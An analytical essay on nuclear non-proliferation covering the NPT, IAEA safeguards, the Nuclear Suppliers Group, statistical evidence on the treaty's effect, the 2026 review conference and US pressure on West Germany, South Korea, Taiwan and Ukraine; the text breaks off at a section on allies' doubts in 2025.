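A government that sees a 50 percent chance that its neighbor is building nuclear weapons should therefore build them too, even though both would prefer that neither did. Now suppose inspectors look for a secret program, with a 60 percent chance of finding one if it exists, and find nothing. The government's estimate should fall from 50 percent to about 29 percent, which is low enough for it not to build.

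Argentina and Brazil come closest to this in practice. Both started nuclear programs in the 1950s, spent long periods under military rule, and refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. In November 1983 Argentina revealed that it had secretly built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil's armed forces had their own secret enrichment program, which the government announced in 1987. They had also dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that looked suitable for a nuclear test. Probably neither government ever decided to build a bomb, but each had reason to wonder whether the other had.

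Argentina and Brazil reduced the suspicion between them in stages. In 1985 their new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, set up a joint group on nuclear policy. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment site the next year. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, threw lime into the Cachimbo shaft in front of the press to mark its closing. In July 1991 the two governments renounced nuclear explosives and created a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Each country reports its nuclear material to the agency, which sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. A further agreement brought in the IAEA from 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

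The NPT cannot have caused the mutual inspections, because they came first. No great power imposed them either, although American limits on nuclear exports had put secretive governments at a disadvantage. This is good evidence that self-interest can produce restraint if governments can check on each other.

It was also an easy case. The two countries had settled their main quarrel, over dams on the Paraná River, in 1979. Their civilian leaders wanted control over what the armed forces were doing and needed foreign credit and technology. Neither country had much reason to fear an attack by the other. If being the only one without a bomb meant a loss of 40 instead of 10, a government should build one whenever it thought the chance that its neighbor had a secret program was above about 8 percent. Inspectors would have to be very good to keep a suspicious rival's estimate below that.

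### Governments that need to be paid or threatened

Inspection alone is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Verdier models regional rivals. He asks what the superpowers would have to offer them. Suppose a state gains z in influence by being the only one armed, and its bomb costs c. It will join the treaty if the reward for joining, a, plus the sanction it avoids, d, at least makes up for what it gives up:

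a + d ≥ z − c

Where z is smaller than c, a state would abstain without a treaty. Verdier suggests that Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco, which all ratified quickly, would have given up the nuclear option for much less than the NPT offered. For states with somewhat more to lose, the treaty's standard terms were enough. Others joined only after a superpower added an incentive, such as a promise of protection or a threat to cut off fuel. A few would have been too hard to persuade, so the superpowers left them out and sometimes punished them. Verdier tested this on membership data and found the expected link between how much a state would lose by complying, the private incentives it received and whether it joined.

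A state that has joined can still cheat. If k is the chance that inspectors catch it and s is the punishment, then on Verdier's assumptions honesty pays when

k(a + s) ≥ z − c

If a cheater stands to gain 6, the reward is worth 2 and the punishment is a loss of 10, inspectors need at least a 50 percent chance of catching the cheater to deter it. A harsher punishment makes up for weaker inspection, but only if inspectors have some chance of catching the cheater and somebody is willing to punish it.

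### Why the superpowers acted together

Punishing other countries is a burden, and the NPT does not assign it to anyone. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) explains why the two superpowers took it on. It argues that both had learned from experience that an ally with its own bomb is hard to lead. France pulled its forces out of NATO's military command in 1966, and China turned openly against Moscow. But if only one superpower restrained its allies, the other could exploit this by letting its own allies arm or by courting the restrained allies that resented the pressure. So each was willing to coerce its allies only if the other did the same.

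The superpowers could coerce some states into abstaining only because most countries needed no coercion. Suppose that keeping the bomb from spreading was worth 100 units of effort to the superpowers together, and that forcing one state to abstain took 10. They would have been willing to coerce up to ten states. If fifty governments had wanted the bomb, the superpowers would have done better to give up. The coercion also helped keep the other states willing to abstain, since a government could renounce the bomb more safely if it expected the superpowers to stop its neighbors from building one.

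Coe and Vaynman support the theory with documents from the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. The reactions fit their predictions. Contrary to earlier studies, they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts Coe and Vaynman's account of why the collusion began. He thinks Moscow worried about West Germany all along, much more than about China, and that the decisive change was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American territory. While the United States was nearly invulnerable, it could share some control over nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk. After it became vulnerable, an ally that could drag it into a nuclear war was a much greater danger.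 Both accounts rest on superpower self-interest. If Nuti is right, though, cooperation against proliferation came partly from mutual deterrence and might not appear between rivals who do not fear each other in that way.

The theory also has to explain why the treaty outlived the Soviet Union. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a 2021 essay by Bressler for CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, when there was no second superpower for the United States to collude with. The United States may by then have been strong enough to enforce the treaty alone, or most members may have wanted it to continue.

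### A fair bargain?

Diplomats usually describe the NPT as a "grand bargain", in which most states forgo the bomb in exchange for nuclear technology and progress on disarmament. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) adds that the non-nuclear-weapon states also give assurances to one another. Erlander and the assurance game describe this part of the treaty.

Critics see the treaty as a cartel presented as a bargain. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) argues that disarmament was never going to happen during the Cold War, since neither superpower would disarm without a world authority to ensure that the other did too. Without disarmament, the treaty kept the other members permanently subordinate, which is why India refused to join. The essay also blames research institutes and foundations that work on the issue for dropping great-power disarmament as a serious goal to protect their funding and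 influence.

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had run American non-proliferation policy in the late 1970s, accepted that the treaty was unequal but defended it. In his view, the inequality could be morally acceptable if the nuclear-armed states kept their weapons only for self-defense, took special care to avoid using them, respected other countries' independence, and worked to rely on the weapons less. He thought the alternatives, more nuclear-armed states or total disarmament, would make nuclear war more likely.

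Only North Korea has left the treaty, and not over disarmament, even though the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their arsenals for decades. This suggests that most members did not make their own restraint conditional on disarmament. Most seem to have stayed for their neighbors' restraint and access to technology, or because leaving would have harmed their interests. Not all of them thought the treaty was fair, and many have since negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

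Scheinman (2021) finds that treaty members still disagree about whether slow disarmament shows bad faith or results from relations among the major powers. They also disagree about whether arms control treaties among those powers affect other states' decisions to seek the bomb.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

The inspections that Article III requires go by the name of safeguards. They resemble a bank audit. A government first declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that handle it. Each plant then keeps a running account of what comes in and goes out. From time to time the operators stop and measure what is there, and inspectors check the books, weigh containers and take samples. They are looking for this quantity:

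material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plutonium store starts with 500 kilograms, receives 120 and ships 90, it should hold 530. If inspectors find only 521, 9 kilograms are missing and someone has to explain why.

Whether 9 kilograms matters depends on how much material a bomb requires. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear weapon, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A skilled designer needs less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

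Inspectors also have to discover a theft early enough for other governments to react. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but would need one to three months if it started with spent reactor fuel. The agency aims to detect the loss of low-enriched uranium within a year, of spent fuel within three months, and of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, which may be too late if the plutonium is already in metal form.

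Large plants are the hardest to check. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurement error is 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone cannot rule out the theft of one bomb's worth from such a plant, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and their own presence on site.

Before 1991, the inspection system concentrated on material that governments had declared, and Iraq, an NPT member, took advantage of this. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret program, parts of which were next to buildings the IAEA had visited regularly. Bressler reports that Iraq had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and that it may have been less than a year from a test. The uranium was imported reactor fuel that the IAEA already had on record. Inspectors had missed Iraq's own enrichment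 plants, which had not yet produced enough uranium for a bomb.

Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's board affirmed that inspectors should verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. This meant checking for undeclared nuclear material as well as confirming that declared material was where the government said it was. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state also reports on its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit these places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, because a few specks of uranium can reveal how highly a plant has been enriching it.

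By 2021, according to CSIS, 133 countries had concluded an Additional Protocol. The protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it. Syria had none when it built a reactor that the IAEA largely missed and that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors did better in North Korea and Iran, where they helped expose hidden activity. The agency could report what it found there, but other governments had to decide on any punishment.

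### Who would sell a bomb program?

In the 1950s and 1960s, a government that wanted nuclear technology could shop around for it. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among sellers helped the bomb spread. A buyer could play sellers off against each other to get lower prices, more sensitive equipment and looser conditions. A seller that insisted on strict inspections would lose the contract to one that didn't. The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", could stop this competition only by organizing the sellers into a cartel.

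India was very good at getting foreign suppliers to compete. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then let the Americans know how much the Soviet Union might offer. They also told Britain enough about their talks with France to worry it, and got the design for a better reactor than the French one. Canada sold India another reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. An American company helped design the plant that extracted its plutonium. India refused to put the imported facilities under international inspection, and in 1974 it used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its first nuclear test.

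Washington saw the danger but feared that if it refused to sell, Moscow would sell on worse terms. Moscow feared the same of Washington. Each seller was in a prisoner's dilemma, because if it alone refused, it would lose the sale and the buyer would still get the technology.

In response to India's 1974 nuclear test, seven supplier countries, including both superpowers, began in 1975 to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to sell enrichment or plutonium plants only rarely, and to sell reactors only under inspection. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block an exception.

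To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and compared sales with the spread of the bomb:

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons |

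Chance could have produced this slowdown, though it probably didn't. If ten states had acquired the bomb at random moments between 1945 and 2014, the chance of seven or more doing so in the first thirty years would be about 8 percent. The other changes of the 1970s are harder to rule out as causes. The NPT took effect four years before India's test, and the United States became more willing to punish states that sought the bomb. Some governments may also have lost interest. Gheorghe counts twelve states that were seeking the bomb or the means to make one quickly in the late 1970s, and only Saudi Arabia by 2014. A cartel could explain why those states failed, but it is less clear why it would make them lose interest.

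The cartel also had gaps. Pakistan built its enrichment program with stolen centrifuge designs and parts it quietly bought from Western companies. India's own nuclear test had inspired the suppliers' rule against selling to countries without full inspections, but in 2008 they exempted India from it under pressure from the United States, which wanted India as a partner.

Each supplier therefore had an interest in making the sale but was safer if nobody made it. Gheorghe expects the cartel to weaken as the world returns to several competing great powers, because those powers will find it harder to agree on rules and on whom to punish.

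### Does joining the treaty make a difference?

No state has built a nuclear weapon while an NPT member under inspection. North Korea left the treaty before its first test. But work by Way and Sasikumar suggests that the treaty may have mainly attracted governments that did not want the bomb.

Statistical studies differ on whether NPT membership is linked to less proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed thirteen that had looked for a link, and Bressler reviews their list in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

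Fuhrmann and Lupu then did their own study, covering 1970 to 2000, and tried to correct for governments choosing whether to join. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances. They paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, nearly a sixfold difference.

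This method can match countries only on traits that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu would have found almost the same results with a treaty that had no effect if 20 percent of non-members but only 3.4 percent of members secretly wanted the bomb, and a third of those governments pursued it in any given year. That would be a very large hidden difference between countries that otherwise look alike. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also indicated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the result. So the treaty probably had some effect, but the factor of six deserves little weight as an estimate of its size.

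CSIS is more doubtful, and calls this a "fundamentally unidentified" question. The ideal experiment would assign countries to the NPT at random, which no government would accept. Bressler still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the best statistical evidence available, and he thinks the treaty has at least made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop.

One reason to agree with him is that governments change. A leader with no interest in the bomb may sign the treaty, and a successor who wants one then has to expel inspectors or deceive them. Either is riskier than never having let them in. The treaty would then restrain a government that had not been persuaded by the superpowers' bribes or by assurance that its rivals would also abstain.

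Kaplow (2014) argues that where each state's restraint depends on the restraint of others, governments watch how well states have complied with the rules so far and adjust their own behavior. His data on violations strongly support this. The pattern fits an assurance game, though a period of general insecurity could also lead several governments to cheat at about the same time without reacting to one another. Kaplow (2015) later argues that enforcement is selective partly because governments judge from a violator's other commitments whether punishment is likely to work. If both arguments are right, letting one violator go unpunished may be sensible in that case but still encourage other states to cheat.

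### Making the treaty permanent

The treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, and its members had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed time. The United States, Britain and Russia wanted it to be permanent. The Clinton administration mobilized its ambassadors in every member country, and State Department officials arranged flights and prepaid hotel rooms so that leaders of Pacific island states could come to New York and vote. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. It also adopted a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

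*The Nonproliferation Complex* argues that the non-nuclear-weapon states gave away their best leverage when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995. With the Cold War over, they could have offered only a limited renewal, or threatened to let the treaty lapse, unless the nuclear-weapon states began to disarm.

The threat would have been hard to believe, because a state that valued the treaty for restraining its neighbors would have hurt itself by ending it. A fixed term would also have weakened the treaty between neighbors. As the end approached, each government would have had less to lose by cheating and more reason to suspect that others were preparing to cheat. Even if permanence suited the nuclear-weapon states better, it made sense for many non-nuclear-weapon states. But the scale of the American campaign suggests that Washington did not trust all of them to agree.

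Five years later, in 2000, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as part of a list of thirteen steps. One was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. Another was to bring into force the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has still not taken effect.

### Three failed conferences

NPT members hold a review conference roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus, so any member can block it. They failed to agree in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but May 2026 was the first time they had failed at three conferences in a row.

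Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recount in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied. The 2026 meeting came after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state whose nuclear plants were under inspection. The United States insisted that the document fault Iran for breaking its inspection obligations and state that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks. On May 22, after four weeks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

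Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes from the three failures that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, though they cannot ignore them. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming the Iran paragraph hides how weak the rest of the document was. The draft had shrunk from thirteen pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), early versions stressed the urgency of disarmament and referred to a successor to New START. The last version called for "constructive dialogue" that might one day help arms control.

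The five nuclear-weapon states were responsible for much of this. They were accusing each other of secret tests and reckless buildups, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. Other members defeated an American attempt to delete support for the nuclear test ban, but a paragraph on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries did disappear. Sethi and Samudra (2026) find that unsurprising, because France had announced an expanded nuclear arrangement with eight European partners less than two months before the conference opened.

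The five nuclear-weapon states were much less united about stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Russia had the paragraph on North Korea's weapons removed, over the objections of South Korea and Japan. During the Cold War, the superpowers colluded both to protect their own position and to enforce the rules on others. In New York the five still agreed on protecting their position, but they disagreed on whom to hold to the rules. Great-power rivalry need not prevent agreement. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Washington and Moscow set their differences aside to reach consensus in 1985, when their arsenals were near their peak.

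Despite the failure in May, the treaty's obligations remain in force, the IAEA's inspections continue and the next conference is due in 2031. But members lost a modest improvement in the draft, which would have required the nuclear-weapon states to discuss reports on their own compliance at the next conference. An American attempt to save the section on the review process as a separate decision also failed. The American delegate said that the world might have witnessed "the end of the relevancy" of these conferences.

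Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, argues that it matters when a review conference ends without an agreed document, because a treaty's strength comes from governments continuing to accept it and invest in it. In his view, three such failures show that governments no longer agree even on what the treaty is for. He may be right, but predictions of the treaty's decline have a poor record. After the 1980 conference failed, American intelligence agencies judged in 1982 that the regime was clearly in trouble, yet dozens of states joined in the next fifteen years, including South Africa, which had built the bomb. If Kaplow is right that governments watch how well others comply, an unpunished violation should do more damage than a conference that ends without a document.

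## Alliance protection, sanctions and security promises

Many of the states best able to build nuclear weapons were allies of the United States, which could influence them in ways the NPT could not. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting the bomb since 1945, over half of them aligned with the United States.

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An ally that believes the promise has less reason to build a bomb of its own. But it comes to depend on its protector, which can then threaten to withdraw its protection.

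### When reassurance works and when threats do

Suppose a country with neither a bomb nor a protector expects to lose 40 to its enemy. A bomb would cut this expected loss to 10 but cost 15. A protector cuts whatever loss remains in proportion to the chance that it would really fight. The ally's total expected loss is then:

| Chance the protector would fight | No bomb | Bomb, still protected | Bomb, protector gone |
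|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| 45% | 22 | 20.5 | 25 |
| 30% | 28 | 22 | 25 |

At 60 percent, the ally is better off without a bomb, so nobody needs to threaten it. At 45 percent, it would build one only if it could keep its protector. At 30 percent, it would build one even if that meant losing its protector. The protector's threat to leave is more effective if the ally would then be exposed for several years before its bomb was ready. If that exposure adds 5 to the last column, the threat works even at 30 percent.

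The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a protector may need to threaten to abandon an ally in danger as well as promise to protect it. Miller (2016) explains in *Article Review 50* that this is because such an ally can never be sure its protector will stay committed, so it wants its own bomb as well. Twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They included Britain, France, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had large numbers of American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil.

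Lanoszka objects that a threat to leave should only make a nervous ally more nervous. In the example, this is true of the bottom row but not the middle row, where the ally has doubts but still has a lot to lose. He also argues that allies judge a promise mainly by the number of American troops in their country, and less by speeches or even the nuclear weapons stationed there.

The United States mostly protected countries with dangerous enemies, which were more likely than others to want a bomb anyway, so twelve out of 27 is not as poor a record for protection as it may seem. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber tried to allow for such differences in a 2014 statistical study, and found that states with security guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. By Lanoszka's count, only one of seven Warsaw Pact members considered the bomb, compared with five of fourteen NATO allies. This difference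 more likely reflects Moscow's tighter control over its allies than greater trust in its promises.

### West Germany

When West Germany joined NATO in 1955, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had already promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. His government wanted to be sure that the United States would fight for it. It also wanted a say in how NATO used nuclear weapons on German soil, and a rank no lower than Britain's or France's.

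In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that America's top military officer wanted to cut the army by a third. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wrote to Washington that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. He then moved Franz Josef Strauss from minister for atomic affairs to defense minister, and joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. France ended the project in 1958.

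Unlike President Eisenhower, President Kennedy objected to a West German bomb. In September 1962 he told Britain's defense minister that if Germany started a weapons program, the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. As a substitute, he offered the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Britain and France disliked the idea, and the Soviet Union came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. President Johnson quietly dropped the plan, and West Germany got a seat on a NATO committee that discussed nuclear planning but made no decisions.

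Gerzhoy's argument that the United States coerced West Germany relies heavily on a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, a leader of the chancellor's party, that a West Germany with its own bomb would "tear apart the Alliance" and go through a period when it "might well be destroyed". Lanoszka replies that Barzel left this warning out of his report to the chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, and that Kiesinger never signed the NPT. His successor, Willy Brandt, signed it in November 1969, soon after taking office. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and the Soviet bloc would not take that policy seriously unless he signed. An American document from the time attributes the progress to an "absence of pressure". West Germany had also obtained changes that let European inspectors carry out the IAEA's checks and made the treaty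 run for 25 years instead of indefinitely.

American leverage had already proved weaker than one might expect. The Johnson administration hinted that it would bring troops home unless West Germany bought enough American weapons to offset what the troops cost. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, West Germany still paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised.

West German leaders nevertheless felt their dependence. In a 1969 remark that Lanoszka quotes, Kiesinger admitted that West Germany could not hold out against a superpower and would have to sign. A general fear of isolation probably did more to bring West Germany into the treaty than Rostow's threat. It is also unclear how much of a weapons effort there was to stop. American intelligence estimated in 1966, as the National Security Archive notes, that West Germany could make enough material for a bomb within two years,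 but in 1963 it had found no sign of any plan to build one.

### South Korea

The American threat had a clearer effect in South Korea. Its president, Park Chung-hee, faced a stronger North Korea backed by China and the Soviet Union. He had sent about 50,000 troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, partly because he believed this would keep American troops in Korea. In 1970 President Nixon announced that he would withdraw a division anyway, which reduced the American force from about 61,000 to 40,000. The number of American nuclear weapons in the country did not change.

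Park set up two weapons agencies that August and started a nuclear program in 1972. According to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017), he reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977. South Korea arranged to buy a reactor from Canada and the design for a plutonium extraction plant from France.

American officials discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons program in late 1974, a few months after India's nuclear test. In a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott warned that North Korea would ask its allies for the same technology and that China and the Soviet Union might feel threatened. In September 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, demanded that South Korea give up the French reprocessing plant and said it could then have the Canadian reactor. The Koreans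 asked why they could not have what other countries had. Sneider answered that Korea was divided and that Japan was also opposed, according to The Korea Times (2008).

The Ford administration threatened to withhold American loans for a nuclear power station, Kori 2. The threat was serious because South Korea's industry was growing quickly and imports had risen from under a tenth of its energy supply to more than half. The administration also pressed France and Canada not to help South Korea, and both eventually cooperated. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant the next year. In return, President Ford kept American troop levels where they were.

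Whether Washington threatened to end the alliance is less certain, because the evidence comes mostly from interviews decades later. Sneider wrote in a secret cable that he would rather look for a compromise than force a confrontation with Park. But he told his British counterpart afterward that he had threatened to end economic aid and remove American nuclear weapons from Korea.

In a June 1975 interview quoted in *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*, Park made his own threat, saying that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. Two years later President Jimmy Carter ordered American ground troops out of the country by 1982, and South Korean ministers again began to hint at building a bomb. Carter wanted Park told that building one would end the security relationship, but Lanoszka points out that this threat had little force when the troops were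 leaving anyway. Carter eventually canceled the withdrawal, but South Korean scientists still carried out secret plutonium experiments in the early 1980s.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's government claimed to be the rightful government of all China and wanted a way to deter the communist government on the mainland, which tested a bomb in 1964. Taiwan started its own program in 1967 and bought a Canadian research reactor that could produce at least ten kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for a bomb. By 1974 the CIA thought Taiwan was running its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

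American pressure led Taiwan's cabinet to declare publicly that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons (Taipei Times, 2007). The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan stop all work that could lead to weapons material and hand over its plutonium, and Taiwan agreed in 1977. In the summer of 1978 American inspectors found signs of a secret uranium enrichment program, and Taiwan had to close that too. President Chiang Ching-kuo complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

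In 1979 the United States recognized the government in Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defense treaty with Taiwan. Arms sales became the main form of American support. Taiwanese scientists later began building another secret plant for extracting plutonium. The United States learned of the plant from Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been working for the CIA and fled in January 1988. Within weeks, American officials made Taiwan stop construction and shut down its largest research reactor.

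Each time Taiwan gave in, the agreement lasted only until its scientists secretly tried again. Lanoszka concludes that spies did more than sanctions to stop them. But the two worked together, since the informant would have been of little use if Washington had had nothing to threaten Taiwan with. Taiwan's government evidently still thought it needed a bomb, and after 1979 it had better reason to think so.

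### Why successful sanctions are hard to see

Most states that came under American sanctions for their nuclear programs continued them. Miller argued in a 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, that this record understates the effect of sanctions, because the threat of sanctions mainly works by deterring states from starting a program.

Suppose that twenty governments want nuclear weapons and that sixteen of them depend on American trade or protection. Fear of sanctions stops these sixteen from starting. The other four go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. A study of only these four cases will find a success rate of 25 percent, although sanctions or the fear of them stopped seventeen of the twenty governments, or 85 percent. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the states that end up under sanctions are the ones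 least likely to give in to them.

The threat of sanctions deters governments only if they expect to be punished. Miller dates this expectation to the late 1970s. The Symington Amendment, passed in 1976, cut off American aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without accepting inspection, and the South Korean and Taiwanese cases showed that Washington was serious. Using data from 1950 to 2000, he found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start weapons programs after that. The governments that still started them were mostly isolated and had less to lose. The timing also helps to explain why West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan took the risk earlier.

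Nobody can name the sixteen governments that fear of sanctions is supposed to have stopped. If they had never wanted a bomb, the record of sanctions would look the same. Miller's comparison between dependent and isolated states reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a country that trades heavily with the United States may also have fewer enemies. The NPT and the suppliers' cartel also date from the 1970s, so they may explain some of the restraint. Lanoszka adds that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have noticed, although they could hardly have missed the sanctions laws.

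### Friends and enemies alike

Gavin calls these American efforts "strategies of inhibition". He argues that stopping the spread of the bomb was as important to American policy as containing communism and keeping the world economy open. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists the means, including alliances, troops, arms sales, sanctions, sabotage, and threats of preventive war. The United States threatened friends such as South Korea and offered deals to enemies such as Iran and North Korea.

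American leaders tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons mainly out of national self-interest. In a passage quoted by Maddux and Macdonald, Gavin says that benefits to global security "may be welcome by-products". A country that can send its forces almost anywhere loses more than others do when a small state gets a bomb.

Self-interest also made American non-proliferation policy inconsistent. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being". Nuti, a critic of Gavin's account, concludes that the United States put non-proliferation second whenever it clashed with a more pressing Cold War aim.

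### Ukraine's Soviet warheads

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, with 176 missiles and about forty bombers to carry them. It also had thousands of short-range weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine had physical custody of the long-range weapons, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles. Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles, and Ukrainian engineers might eventually have found a way around the codes. But Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads, and its economy was collapsing. The missiles were also poorly suited to deterring a neighbor because they were designed to reach the United States.

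Ukraine's parliament declared in 1990 that the country would be free of nuclear weapons. After independence, its leaders increasingly worried about Russia and argued that the warheads belonged to Ukraine, which should therefore receive money and a security guarantee for giving them up. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and receive fuel for its power stations as compensation for the uranium in the warheads. The United States promised at least $175 million to help dismantle the weapons, as well as economic aid.

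The security promises came in the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it and not to coerce it economically. They also promised to ask the United Nations Security Council to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, though Russia could veto any action. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight, like the one the United States had toward its NATO allies. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day, and the last warheads left the country in June 1996.

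Mariana Budjeryn's history of these negotiations, *Inheriting the Bomb*, argues that the NPT shaped Ukraine's choice. The treaty had no category for a country that had inherited nuclear weapons, so Ukraine could join only by giving them up. Keeping them would have made it an outcast just as it was seeking recognition as a new European state. Sagan made a similar argument in 1996. Budjeryn and Sagan are probably right that the treaty mattered, but Western governments had also made aid and good relations depend on disarmament. Because the treaty norm and Western pressure both pushed Ukraine to disarm, we can't tell from the outcome how much the norm would have achieved alone.

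In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might attack and no Western country would promise to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Lee and Nacht, 2020) cites the Budapest Memorandum as an agreement that failed because a party stopped complying.

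A working Ukrainian arsenal would probably have made the invasions much less likely, but Ukraine did not have one to keep. It would have had to spend years taking control of the missiles and learning to maintain the warheads, with little money, few friends and an alarmed Russia next door. Giving the weapons up may have been the best choice available in 1994, even though the promises failed. Other governments can still learn from the invasions that a written promise offers little protection without troops or a duty to fight behind it. Anyone who asks a government to give up nuclear weapons in future will probably have to offer more than that.

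### Allies' doubts in 2025 and 2026

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, many allies became less sure that the United States would fight for them. That March he said he would not defend NATO members that spent too little on their own forces, and he temporarily stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence.

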